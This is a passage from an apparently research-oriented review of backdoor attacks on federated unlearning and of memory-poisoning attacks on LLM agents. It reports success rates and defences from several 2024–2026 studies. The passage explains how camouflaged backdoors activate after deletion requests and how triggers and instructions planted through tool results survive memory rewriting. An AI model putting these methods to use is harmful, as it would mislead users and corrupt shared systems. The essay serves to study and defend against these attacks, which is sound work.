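Changing the aggregation rule made little difference either. With FedSGD, the success rate of the CIFAR-10 patch rose from 12.91% to 99.84% after retraining. Success rates also rose sharply with FedProx, a third rule that discourages clients from moving far from the shared model. But the published FedProx figures probably contain a mix-up. The paper reports clean accuracy of 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with the patch and 83.9% on MNIST with the watermark, while in every other test MNIST is in the high nineties and CIFAR-10 in the eighties. If the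 two sets of results were swapped, the FedProx figures fit the general pattern, and the unusually weak result reported for MNIST disappears.

Lu and colleagues varied the amount of camouflage from half to twice the amount of poison. As camouflage increased, the attack's success rate before the unlearning request fell from about 40% to below 20%, while the rate afterwards stayed above 90% on MNIST and around 80% on CIFAR-10. More camouflage therefore hid the backdoor better without weakening it later. Camouflage was less effective on CIFAR-100, where the success rate before the request was about 39% with equal amounts of poison and camouflage, and 24% to 27% with twice as much camouflage as poison.

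The simple counting model from the centralized case predicts 67% when there is half as much camouflage as poison and 33% when there is twice as much, so camouflage hid the backdoor better here than the model predicts. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging, which mixes the attacker's gradients with honest ones. If that were right, I would expect FedSGD to hide the backdoor least, since its averaging is close to ordinary centralized training. But the success rate before the request was lower with FedSGD than with federated averaging for both triggers on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The explanation may still be partly right, but testing it would require running the same attack centrally, which the paper doesn't do.

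Lu and colleagues kept the amount of poison fixed, so their experiments don't show how little would be enough for the attack to work. They also didn't vary the number of participants.

They checked whether an honest client's deletion request could activate the backdoor by accident, and it didn't. The patch's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.55% to 10.22%, and the watermark's barely changed. Zhao and colleagues found that random deletions strengthened a backdoor in a centralized model, but they used gradient ascent and their model had no camouflage.

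The results on existing defences are harder to interpret. Some servers replace the average with a rule that resists extreme updates. The median rule takes the middle value for each weight, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. With these rules, the attack's success rate was 1% to 7% before the unlearning request and 77% to 96% after it.

This is surprising, because once the camouflage is gone, the attacker's client is training on ordinary poison, which such rules can often filter out. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of 100 clients on MNIST, 20 of them malicious, an ordinary backdoor succeeded 99% of the time with plain averaging but only 1% with either robust rule. Lu and colleagues don't say whether their server kept using the robust rule during unlearning. If it went back to plain averaging, the experiment shows only that the robust rule has to stay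 on during unlearning. If it kept the rule, five very different clients may be too few for the rule to work.

Lu and colleagues also ran the Neural Cleanse detector. It missed BadFU, but it also missed an ordinary backdoor and flagged a clean model as backdoored, so its failure to detect BadFU is weak evidence that the camouflage works.

### Changing one person's result with a deletion request

In *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has a different aim. Several banks train a shared credit model, and one wants it to give a low rating to a particular customer of another bank. The attacker uses no trigger and plants no poison during training.

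The attacker estimates which of its own training records most help the model classify the target correctly, then asks the server to unlearn altered versions of them, with features closer to the target's. Unlearning these versions removes more information about the target than intended, which moves the model's decision boundary (the line between one class and another) past the target. Lu and colleagues object that the altered records may never have been in the training data, so the attack breaks the rule, which BadFU follows, that only training data can be unlearned. But in a federation, a server that can't see the records would have trouble enforcing that rule.

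In the main tests, two of the 10 or 20 clients were malicious, and their requests covered 0.3% of the data. The attack succeeded if the model misclassified a chosen target after unlearning, so the success rates aren't directly comparable with BadFU's. When the clients had similar data, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on average across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of shopping records. Unlearning without the attack caused at most 15% of targets to be misclassified. When the clients' data differed, the average success rates were 84% on CIFAR-10, 70% on the shopping records and 49% on MNIST.

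The attack did worse on real credit records, the case that motivates the paper, with an average success rate of 55%. The credit model was only about 56% accurate before any unlearning. Chen and colleagues suggest that numerical and categorical features are harder to manipulate than pictures.

### Would the FedMUA defence notice BadFU?

Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients sent larger updates than honest ones in the early rounds of unlearning. Their defence multiplies updates whose size is above the upper quartile by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.1, the attack success rate fell to 35% on the shopping records, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. Without the defence, the averages were between 84% and 93%.

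No one has published a test of this defence against BadFU, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would work. During training, the BadFU attacker trains on its own data and sends the result without amplifying it. Lu and colleagues say that these updates are indistinguishable from normal ones, but they don't report a comparison of update sizes. When the federation retrains after the request, the attacker does the same without the camouflage data. Its updates might even be smaller than before, because the poison and camouflage labels no longer conflict. The defence might work better with FedU, because there the attacker subtracts the estimated influence of many samples at once, which could produce an unusually large update.

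The cutoff is also a problem because, taken literally, a rule that flags everything above the upper quartile always flags about a quarter of the clients, even when all are honest. Chen and colleagues tested the defence on clients with similar data, where an unusually large update is a meaningful warning. BadFU assumes institutions with very different data, and a specialist hospital could easily send large updates for innocent reasons. The defence might then shrink that hospital's contribution and leave the attacker's unchanged.

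The federation can later remove the attacker completely, along with the poison, but only if it identifies which client to remove. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) describes one way to do this without full retraining. The method uses the client's recent updates to estimate its harmful influence, then subtracts that influence. It also needs a small clean dataset on the server.

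### More participants

FedMUA suggests that an attack through deletion weakens when attackers make up a smaller share of participants. With two malicious clients, the attack worked well in federations of up to 20 clients, but its success rate dropped sharply at 60, where the attackers were about 3% of the total. With one attacker among 20 clients, the success rate was above 60% on CIFAR-10 but only 10% on MNIST. With four attackers among 20, it averaged about 80%. BadFU's single attacker also makes up 20% of its federation, so its published results cover only a case that favours the attacker.

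Chen and colleagues also tested the original camouflage attack, *Hidden Poison*, in their federation. It almost never succeeded on MNIST and succeeded at most about 20% of the time on CIFAR-10. They explain that averaging dilutes the poison, so the attack needs more of it, but raising the share of malicious requests to 10% helped only slightly. This is evidence that not every camouflage attack will work in a federation. It doesn't contradict BadFU, though, because in this comparison Hidden Poison had to change the model's answers on chosen test examples, while BadFU's attacker can add a conspicuous trigger to the input.

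Other research on federated unlearning already uses larger simulations. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) has 64 clients, 16 of which take part in each round. A lone BadFU attacker would join only a quarter of the rounds on average. If every client had 10,000 pictures, the attacker's 850 triggered pictures would make up 0.13% of the training data, compared with 1.7% in the original experiment. Lu and colleagues expect the attack to need stronger poisoning methods in such large federations, where each client participates less often and honest clients counteract the attack more.

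A larger federation also has more members who could abuse somebody else's deletion. *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a client opposed to a deletion can reconstruct the deleted data from what unlearning reveals. The client can then stop the model from forgetting the data or make it perform worse on them. Wang and colleagues describe malicious clients that send crafted updates during unlearning to keep a poisoned model poisoned. In both cases, the person who requested the deletion may be innocent.

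All the BadFU experiments used image classifiers, and Lu and colleagues list text and generative models as untested, so it is unknown whether the attack would work on the language models inside agents. The BadFU experiments also had few participants, but that is a weaker reason to doubt the attack would work on agents, because the FederatedSkill experiments had only three clients. Agents that share written skills may not get even the partial protection of averaging, because a coordinator that merges text can copy one client's entire rule into the shared library.

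## How does harmful content get into an agent's long-term memory and stay there?

To poison an agent's memory, an attacker first has to get a false note in front of the agent. The attack then succeeds only if the agent stores the note, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

Suppose the hospital's booking agent reads a scheduling guide in which an attacker has written that the surgical clinic no longer needs to hear about blood thinners. After the session, a language model rewrites what seems worth keeping as short entries. It may omit the false claim or make it vague. When a later patient books an operation, the memory system gives the agent the few entries whose embeddings are closest to the new request, so the false claim must rank among them to reach the agent. Even then, the agent may disregard it because the patient's file contradicts it.

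The chance of harm is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

With an 80% chance at each step, the attack works about half the time.

Storage can also strengthen a claim. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note that when a system condenses a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson can look more authoritative than the original and be retrieved more often. In one experiment they describe, agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

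### Three ways in

AgentPoison, which Zhaorun Chen and colleagues published in 2024, assumes the attacker can write directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base. In practice, this would take a break-in, an insider or a database that accepts outside contributions. The attacker plants a few records and optimises a trigger so that queries containing it retrieve those records. According to Lin and colleagues, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned.

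An attacker can carry out MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) using only ordinary conversation with the agent, but must be one of its users, and the victim's agent must read from the same memory. A shared assistant in a workplace chat channel meets both conditions. Keeping each user's memory separate prevents the attack, although a federation that passes lessons between users' agents may make it possible again.

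An attacker can also put harmful content in a document, web page, email or tool result that the agent reads while doing its job. This requires no account and no contact with the victim, but the attacker can't see whether the agent stored anything, and has to guess how the memory system will rewrite the text and what users will ask later.

### Six attacks on two agents

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark for attacks by people who control only such outside material. Its 3,240 test cases cover four reasons an agent might store something: the agent was told to remember it, has a standing policy to keep useful information, is condensing a long session to save space, or is turning a completed task into a reusable skill.

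The benchmark tested two open-source assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the malicious instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in memory, even if the agent never acts on it. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is measured in a follow-up session with a related question. It is the share of successfully stored cases in which the agent's response followed the stored instruction.

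The "both" columns below multiply the two rates.

| Attack | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | Both | Hermes ASR | Hermes RSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 37% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59% |
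| False fact that looks like useful background | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27% |
| Invented record of a successful task | 31.67% | 11.72% | 4% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26% |
| Harmful step inside a reusable skill | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 43% |

The paper reports an ASR of 50.46% and an RSR of 41.05%, each averaged across the two agents. Neither figure is the chance that an attack works from start to finish. That chance comes from multiplying the rates within each attack type and averaging the results, as *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does when it reuses the benchmark. The result is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, so the choice of agent matters far more than the averages suggest.

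Much of the gap comes from differences in retrieval. Hermes loads its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry is always in the model's context. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Hermes also stores information more readily, which probably makes it both more useful on long projects and easier to poison.

These results come from a single model. In the email, chat and web-browsing cases, Dash and colleagues also labelled the poisoned material untrusted and placed it next to the user's request, so the agent didn't have to fetch it. The label may have made the agent more careful than it would be in ordinary use. But an agent that had to find the material itself might never have read it.

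### From storage to action

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of malicious instructions over many more sessions. They chained office, travel, banking and chat tasks into 155 sequences and added one malicious instruction to a tool result, usually in the first session. The attacker did nothing after that. The table shows results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one type of task, using the model GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. For the last column, another model first improved the malicious text by testing versions on practice tasks.

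| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Runs with at least one such task | Same, with improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
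| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

Four of the five systems almost always stored the poison, so their storage rates are little help in judging which is safer. Graphiti retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the malicious text word for word, but its search returns facts about how things are related, and those facts didn't include it. When the systems retrieved the poison, the agent carried out the attack in about a quarter of cases, or 14% with Mem0. A poisoned entry can therefore stay in memory for a long time without causing an attack.

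Harmful content can also multiply. When an agent acts on a malicious instruction, the memory system records that session too, and the new entry may repeat the instruction. With A-MEM, in about 40% of the tasks that retrieved poisoned entries, at least one of those entries had picked up the poison after the original attack. The improved text raised this to 63%. Deleting only the first poisoned entry would leave these later ones in place.

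A large store of harmless memories appears to give some protection against the attack. In another test, Yang and colleagues mixed all four types of task and first filled each system's memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. The poison then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. The systems stored the poison about as often as without these conversations, but retrieved it much less because it competed with more records. Even so, 45% of the runs with Memora had at least one affected task.

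Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured separately whether attack text was written to memory, retrieved and used, across four memory systems and three agent frameworks. Each memory store held 1,000 harmless entries, including ones with the correct answers. Their attack, PipePoison, tests text on the attacker's own copies of such systems and revises it based on which step fails.

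On average, the harmful content survived being written to memory in 76.1% of cases, the system retrieved an entry made from the poisoned text in 94.2%, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 73.4%. The retrieval rate can be higher than the writing rate because it includes entries whose harmful part was removed by rewriting. Without poison, the agents did what the attacker wanted only 0.35% of the time, so the poisoned memory caused the behaviour.

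These success rates are much higher than MemoryDojo's, probably because the later questions all concerned the subject that the attacker had prepared for, whereas many of MemoryDojo's later tasks may have given the poison no chance to affect the agent. The papers' retrieval rates aren't comparable either. Dash and colleagues count "retrieval success" when the agent followed the stored instruction, Zang and colleagues when something derived from the poison was among the top five results, and Yang and colleagues when at least a fragment of the poison came up in a later task.

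Measuring the steps separately also showed that they interfere with one another. Zang and colleagues tested four earlier attacks and found that when the attacker adjusted the text to make it easier to retrieve, the harmful content survived writing in 47.3% of cases, down from 59.4%. The writing step also removed some of the wording that retrieval depended on. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time when the researchers put the original text straight into the store, but only 77.9% of the time after the memory system had rewritten it.

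Rewriting gives some accidental protection, but an attacker who can rehearse will get around much of it. In one setting, the full version of PipePoison, which gets feedback on each step of the attack, succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 43% when the only feedback was whether the whole attack had worked. The full version still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time when the victim's model, memory system and framework all differed from those used in rehearsal.

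### Does the poison survive the memory system's own upkeep?

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent is protected by rewriting what goes into its memory. They built a personal, a medical and a financial agent, gave each 2,000 harmless entries, and tried to plant one poisoned entry through a single turn of conversation. When the memory stored text unchanged, the AgentPoison attack succeeded on 43% to 72% of questions containing the trigger. The success rate fell to between 6% and 31% with A-Mem, which rewrites what it stores, and to at most 2% with LangMem and Mem0. The memory systems often dropped the trigger as noise, stored it separately from the harmful content or reworded it.

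An attacker with the direct access that AgentPoison originally assumed would bypass this rewriting and could still do harm despite these figures. With Mem0, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 3% to 14% for MINJA, while Zang and colleagues measured 40% to 53%. Both teams had adapted the attack to their own experiments, and Zang and colleagues delivered it through tool results. It's therefore unclear whether rewriting defeats the older attacks in general.

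The MemPoison attack is designed to survive the rewriting. It joins the trigger and the harmful claim in one coherent statement so the system keeps them together, and it makes the trigger resemble a name because language models tend to keep names unchanged. It also optimises the trigger so that texts containing it have similar embeddings. This makes the poisoned entry easy to retrieve with a question that contains the trigger, and unlikely to be retrieved otherwise. Across the three agents and the three rewriting systems, the attack succeeded 77% to 95% of the time.

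After storing entries, memory systems consolidate several into a summary, update old ones with newer information, and discard those that seem unimportant. To see whether poisoned content survives these changes, Wang and colleagues planted it, ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue, and then tested the agent again. Accuracy in the table is the share of ordinary questions that the agent answered correctly.

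| Type of upkeep | Attack success after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | Accuracy after 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 96% | 92% | 93% | 81% |
| Updating | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Forgetting | 95% | 90% | 94% | 86% |

The poison outlasted some of the agent's legitimate knowledge. Consolidation lowered the agent's accuracy by 12 points but the attack's success rate by only 4. Wang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to summaries that blur details or introduce errors. The poison had some advantages because it was compact, resembled nothing else in the store and could be worded to seem important.

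Forty rounds is not many for an assistant someone uses every day. Also, "forgetting" in this test means automatic pruning, so the results don't show what would happen if a user corrected the false claim or asked the agent to delete it.

These results are compatible with MemoryDojo, where harmless memories weakened the attack considerably, because Wang and colleagues measured success only on questions that contained the trigger. A trigger designed for retrieval can bring up its entry even in a crowded store, while MemoryDojo's poison had to be retrieved during ordinary tasks. To get this reliability, the attacker has to put the trigger in front of the agent a second time, for instance in another document.

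The choice of model mattered most when the model also controlled what went into memory. When the memory system wrote the memories and the model only generated answers, the attack succeeded 82% to 95% of the time with all seven models tested, including 88% with Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues also attacked Hermes, where the same model does both jobs. There the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time with four of the seven models tested, but 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude stored the poisoned content in 20% of attempts and acted on it more often than not once it was stored, so most of the protection came from not storing it.

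### Equal success rates, unequal harm

Suppose one false memory makes the booking agent send reminders a day late, and another makes it stop asking about blood thinners. If each changes the agent's behaviour in three out of four bookings, they have the same success rate, but the second is more serious.

Zou and colleagues propose a measure of severity called counterfactual memory regret. They start two copies of an agent from the same state, give one a clean memory entry and the other an altered one, and set both the same later tasks. Each task has a list of checks, and the loss $L$ is the share of checks that the agent fails. The regret is the average difference in loss:

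$$\text{CMR} = \mathbb{E}\left[L^{\text{edited}} - L^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

In one task, the agent had to email a meeting summary and a file to a client. The checks covered the recipient, the summary and the attachment. With a clean memory, the agent passed all three. With one altered detail in memory, it sent the same email to the wrong recipient and failed one check, so the regret was 1/3. The result was the same in all 30 pairs of runs.

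Zou and colleagues tested whether the memory edits most likely to succeed are also the most severe, by choosing edits from a fixed set in three ways. Edits chosen at random succeeded 57.6% of the time and had a regret of 0.683. Choosing for success raised the success rate to 75.3% but barely changed the regret, to 0.696. Choosing for severity gave a success rate of 71.3% and a regret of 0.783. Ranking the attacks by success rate alone would therefore have put the most damaging one second.

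An attack can have a success rate well above zero even when the average shows no harm. In this study, an attack succeeds when the agent completes a task with a clean memory but fails it with a poisoned one. MINJA succeeded 13.6% of the time in one test with GPT-4o. But its average regret was −0.097, with zero inside the margin of error, because the agent did better on some other tasks with the poisoned memory.

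If every check has equal weight, sending confidential minutes to a stranger adds as much to counterfactual regret as forgetting the attachment. Zou and colleagues recalculated their main comparison with double weight on payments, irreversible actions and actions involving outside tools, and their severity-guided attack still outperformed the general attacks they compared it with. But the measure remains a count of failed requirements, so somebody still has to decide how bad each failure would be in a real hospital or bank.

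### Why prompt-injection defences cover only part of the problem

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows them straight away. Content that poisons an agent's memory can arrive in the same web pages and emails, so prompt-injection detectors might also stop it. Dash and colleagues tested four of these detectors on MPBench.

The best defense, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as a guard. It caught 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 38.3% of the attacks. CommandSans caught 52.3% but also flagged 45% of harmless inputs. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more often than attacks, at 53.3% compared with 23%.

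The detectors look for signs of an instruction, which some poison doesn't contain. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands and repeated claims, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. A false statement about a company's network policy, for example, can read like a true one. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for these disguised attacks from 18.3% to 46.7%. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks slightly reduced its overall detection rate.

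Poisoned memories are also hard to detect because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the poison enters in one session and takes effect in another, perhaps weeks later. A detector that examines one session at a time cannot connect the two events. The first session may contain no harmful action, and in the second the harmful text comes from the agent's own memory, which the agent treats as trustworthy.

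Filters that look for odd wording have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues tested one that rejects memory entries to which a language model assigns low probability. At its strictest setting, it stopped AgentPoison completely and cut MemPoison's success rate to 40%, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. Paraphrasing both the entries and the questions also stopped AgentPoison, but MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

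Checks on stored memory look more promising than filters on incoming text. In tests with GPT-4o, Zou and colleagues found that a filter reduced the average regret caused by their attack from 0.479 to only 0.442, while auditing the stored entries reduced it to 0.261. Combining an audit with records of where entries came from and a confirmation step reduced it to 0.210, but slightly lowered the agent's performance on harmless tasks. The remaining harm was substantial, and Zang and colleagues report that PipePoison succeeded 41% to 66% of the time against each of eight defences.

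## What remains after an agent is told to forget?

The simplest remedy for a poisoned or unwanted memory is to tell the agent to forget it, but in current systems the information often stays in the memory store. Even after a proper deletion, it can remain in summaries, in the model's weights or in a source that the agent can search again.

### Asking in the conversation

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, from October 2026, tests such requests with a benchmark called BEMULA. In it, 50 invented users talk to an assistant over many sessions and sometimes ask it to forget something. Some of the 135 requests name a single fact, such as a home address. Others cover a combination of facts, everything medical, everything from a given period, or a conclusion the user never stated but that follows from other facts. The rest replace an old value with a new one.

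A system that never stored the address would seem to have forgotten it. Each dialogue therefore has a second version in which small talk replaces the request to forget, and a system normally gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can still recall the fact in that version. Further questions test whether the system retains unrelated facts and can learn a new fact of the same kind. Others test whether role play, yes-or-no guessing or three similar tricks can extract the old fact.

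The benchmark covered six memory systems and a model that had the whole conversation in its prompt. The table shows the results with two of the three language models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| System | Forgot (GPT) | Kept unrelated facts (GPT) | Resisted extraction (GPT) | Forgot (DeepSeek) | Kept unrelated facts (DeepSeek) | Resisted extraction (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
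| Whole conversation in prompt | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
| Plain retrieval of past turns | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 11.8% |
| LangMem | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.7% |
| Mem0 | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% | 17.0% | 86.7% | 12.6% |
| A-MEM | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 54.0% | 21.2% |
| LightMem | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 94.0% | 10.4% |
| SimpleMem | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% | 17.9% | 84.7% | 20.0% |

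No system fully passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). This is a harsh measure, because one wrong answer to any question about the request, or about unrelated facts in the same dialogue, fails the whole request. If a system had an independent 36% chance of resisting each of five extraction attempts, it would resist all five only 0.6% of the time. The separate scores in the table are more informative, but also poor.

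Most of the systems have no way to turn the request into a deletion. Plain retrieval stores the sentence "please forget my address" next to the address. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes and never edits them, while LightMem updates its memory only offline. LangMem does delete, but with GPT-5.6-Luna it also deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, such as a user's street address. The DeepSeek model with the whole conversation in its prompt tended to refuse too much. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it gave a blanket answer that it didn't have the information.

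Replacing an old value worked best. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value was still in the store, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it.

### Deleted facts that other records reveal

Calling a delete function works much better, at least for direct questions. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested four setups that delete the stored entry, and each revealed the deleted fact in fewer than 1% of 1,053 direct questions. A model that kept the whole conversation and was only told not to use the fact revealed it 17% of the time. One of the four deleting setups was Mem0, which forgot the least in BEMULA with GPT-5.6-Luna. Presumably Mem0 deletes reliably when an application tells it to, but often fails to recognise a deletion request in a conversation.

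Indirect questions are harder to defend against. One of the benchmark's invented users had told the agent that they preferred diving in warm tropical water. The researchers deleted this entry and every photo attached to it. Seven photos attached to other facts remained, and together they showed a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline. A vision model inferred the deleted preference from these photos.

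The model recovered 12.0% of 300 deleted facts from the user's remaining photos, compared with 0.3% when given photos of unrelated users and none without photos. The remaining text revealed 18.3% of the deleted facts, but it didn't reveal 47% of those recovered from photos, so checking only the text would miss many leaks. When an automated check also deleted photos whose content was related to the fact, recovery from photos fell to 2.0%, but 21% of the photos the user had wanted to keep were deleted too.

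Wang and Zhang sort the traces of a fact by how a system could find and delete them. The system can find the text entry directly, but it can find a summary or an attached photo only if it recorded the connection when it stored them. Clues scattered across other photos have no such connection to record, so the system would have to examine what those photos show.

Whether such clues count as a failure depends on the standard. Exact unlearning aims to produce the system that would have existed without the deleted record, but a model in that system could still draw the same conclusion from the other photos. Wang and Zhang set a stricter standard, under which nobody should be able to recover the fact from anything the same user stored. Exact unlearning may satisfy someone who withdraws one document, but a person who wants a diagnosis forgotten probably needs the stricter standard.

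### Backflow between memory and weights

When a developer fine-tunes a model on an agent's logs, the same information may end up in both memory and weights, so information deleted from one can be restored from the other. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow.

Suppose the hospital deletes our patient's conversation from the booking agent's memory but leaves the fine-tuned weights alone. Weeks later, a colleague asks the agent for an example of a cancelled operation. The model reproduces her case from its weights, and the memory system saves the exchange as a new record. Now suppose the hospital edits the weights but overlooks a summary in memory. The agent retrieves the summary and repeats it, and the next round of fine-tuning may put that information back into the weights.

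*Can Agents Truly Forget?*, also from October 2026, measures forgetting in weights, memory and tools together. Its benchmark, AUBench, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, so any information a model has about them must come from what the researchers gave it. The paper tests three approximate unlearning methods for removing ten of the authors from a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 8 billion weights. All three methods train the model to make the old answers less likely. Gradient difference also trains the model on the authors it should keep, KL minimisation keeps its outputs for those authors close to the original ones, and negative preference optimisation weakens the training as the old answers become unlikely.

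The researchers then asked about the ten authors, with and without a Mem0 memory and a search tool for local pages. They scored each answer out of 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. Before unlearning, Llama scored 49.8 and Qwen 43.6.

| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 |
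| Llama, KL minimisation | 47.9 | 45.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| Llama, negative preference optimisation | 27.0 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, negative preference optimisation | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |

Memory raised the score in five of six cases, and the paper concludes that memory can restore answers that unlearning removed from the weights. The evidence for this is unclear. According to a figure caption, neither the memory nor the search pages contained any record of the forgotten authors, but elsewhere the paper counts 200 author records in the search pages, which would be all of them. If the caption is right, the memory can't have supplied the answers. Entries about other authors may instead have shown the model what a typical answer looks like, which would raise a score that counts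 shared words.

The results show that testing the weights alone can be misleading. Of the three methods tried on Qwen, KL minimisation seemed to make the model forget the most when the researchers tested only the weights, and the least when the agent had both memory and search.

### Looking it up again

An agent can still use a tool to look up a fact that has been deleted from its weights and memory if it has access to the source. The booking agent might forget that a patient takes blood thinners and then read it again in the hospital's record system. A search query or link saved from an earlier task could lead the agent back to that record. Deletion therefore has to remove either the source or the agent's access to it.

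AUBench doesn't demonstrate this, because the search tool lowered the agents' average scores for both forgotten authors (from 29.7 to 12.9) and other authors (from 34.9 to 17.3). The scores were low mostly because the agents couldn't use the tool properly. With search alone, Qwen returned an empty answer to between 25% and 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, depending on the method. Search also contributed almost nothing to Qwen's score of 36.9 with both memory and search, since the agent called the tool for only 0.5% of those questions.

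### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose a method against backflow called Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), which cleans the memory first and the weights second.

The memory part depends on a graph that the system builds as it stores records. Each conversation, summary, reflection and knowledge-graph entry is a node, and each record links to whatever the system made from it. Each node has a reference count. The paper defines this as the number of records that depend on the node, but the procedure only makes sense if the count is the number of sources the node still has.

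After a deletion request, the system works in this order:

1. It adds the identifiers of the target memories to a blocklist, so that retrieval skips them immediately.
2. It follows the links to everything it made from those memories. It marks reflections as outdated, lowers the count of entries that have other sources, and deletes entries whose count reaches zero.
3. It deletes the target memories and their embeddings. When the blocklist exceeds 100 entries, it also rebuilds the search index.
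4. It trains the model to forget the same content.

Memory comes first so that the agent can't retrieve the old content while the model is learning to forget it. The blocklist alone wouldn't stop backflow, because it contains identifiers, and if the model reproduced the patient's case from its weights, the new record would have a different identifier. Only the last step addresses that problem.

For the weights, Wang and colleagues minimise

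$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CE}}^{D_R} + \lambda_F T^2 L_{\text{KL}}^{D_F}$$

The first term is the model's ordinary prediction error on the retain set $D_R$. The second measures how far the model's output probabilities on the forget set $D_F$ are from those of an untrained, randomly initialised model. The weight $\lambda_F$ sets how much forgetting counts relative to retaining, and the temperature $T$ evens out the probabilities before the comparison.

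Suppose a question has four possible answers and the ignorant model gives each a probability of 25%. If the trained model gives the correct answer 97% and the others 1% each, the distance in the second term is about 1.22. Gradient ascent would push the correct answer towards zero, perhaps to 1%, with 33% for each of the others. The distance would then fall to 0.24 but not to zero, because the unusually low probability of the correct answer still reveals information about it. The distance reaches zero only when all four answers have 25%.

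The experiments used a medical model with 8 billion weights, a memory of 2,000 entries and three sets of medical questions. In one test, the researchers used SBU to make the system forget 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of professional exam questions. Accuracy on these fell from 89% to 73%, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed at about 92%. The researchers also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a given question. The attack's score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper's headline figure, a 24.8% improvement in privacy, compares a rescaled version of this score with that of the weakest other method.

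By the standard of exact unlearning, SBU made the model forget too much. Before unlearning, the model did about as well on the 100 questions in the forget set as on questions it had never seen. A model retrained without those 100 questions would therefore presumably still answer around 90% of them correctly, using general medical knowledge, whereas accuracy after SBU dropped to 73%.

The memory part worked better, though not completely. The memory system's accuracy on forget-set questions fell from 78% to 14% on MedQA, from 84% to 30% on a second dataset, and from 68% to 26% on a third. Its accuracy on questions it was meant to still answer barely changed.

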